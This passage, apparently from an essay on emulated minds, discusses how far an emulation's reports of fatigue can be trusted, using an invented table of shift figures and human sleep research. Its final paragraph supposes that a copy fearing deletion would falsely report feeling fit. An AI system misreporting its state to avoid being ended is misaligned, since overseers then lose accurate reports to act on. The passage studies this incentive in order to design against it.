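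### Acting on a report of being unfit

Even with these checks, it would still be worth asking an emulation how it feels, though its answer would be useful mainly when it says it is unfit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an emulation is impaired on 20 of every 100 shifts, says so on 6 of those 20, and mistakenly reports being unfit on 4 of the other 80.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Chance that it is impaired |
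|---|---|---|---|
| Reports being unfit | 6 shifts | 4 shifts | 60% |
| Reports being fit | 14 shifts | 76 shifts | 16% |

Before asking, the operator would put the chance that the emulation is impaired at 20 per cent. A report of being unfit raises it to 60 per cent, while a report of being fit lowers it only to 16 per cent. The emulation wrongly reports being fit far more often than it wrongly reports being unfit, because it fails to notice most of the shifts on which it is impaired.

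Human evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In Anderson and colleagues' driving experiment, high sleepiness ratings preceded every near-crash, but when people sleep too little at night, their lapses can increase without a rise in sleepiness to warn them. Strong sleepiness is therefore a good reason to stop, but someone who doesn't feel sleepy may still be unfit to continue.

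Resting an emulation that wrongly reported being unfit would waste little time. At 1,000 times human speed, a full night's sleep takes less than half a minute, and a rested copy might be able to do the work in the meantime. An emulation that reports being unfit should therefore be allowed to rest without first failing a reaction-time test. It may have noticed a problem that the test does not measure, such as losing track of a complicated job. However, an emulation's report that it is fit should never override a failed test or an exceeded limit on time awake.

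Self-reporting would work only if the emulation had nothing to fear from saying it was tired. Hanson thinks emulations would regard the ending of a short-lived copy as forgetting part of a day, not as death. If he is wrong, a copy that expected to be deleted for admitting it was tired would have a strong reason to say it felt fine. Airline rules protect tired pilots from having to fly, but an emulation might need a promise that it would be run again.
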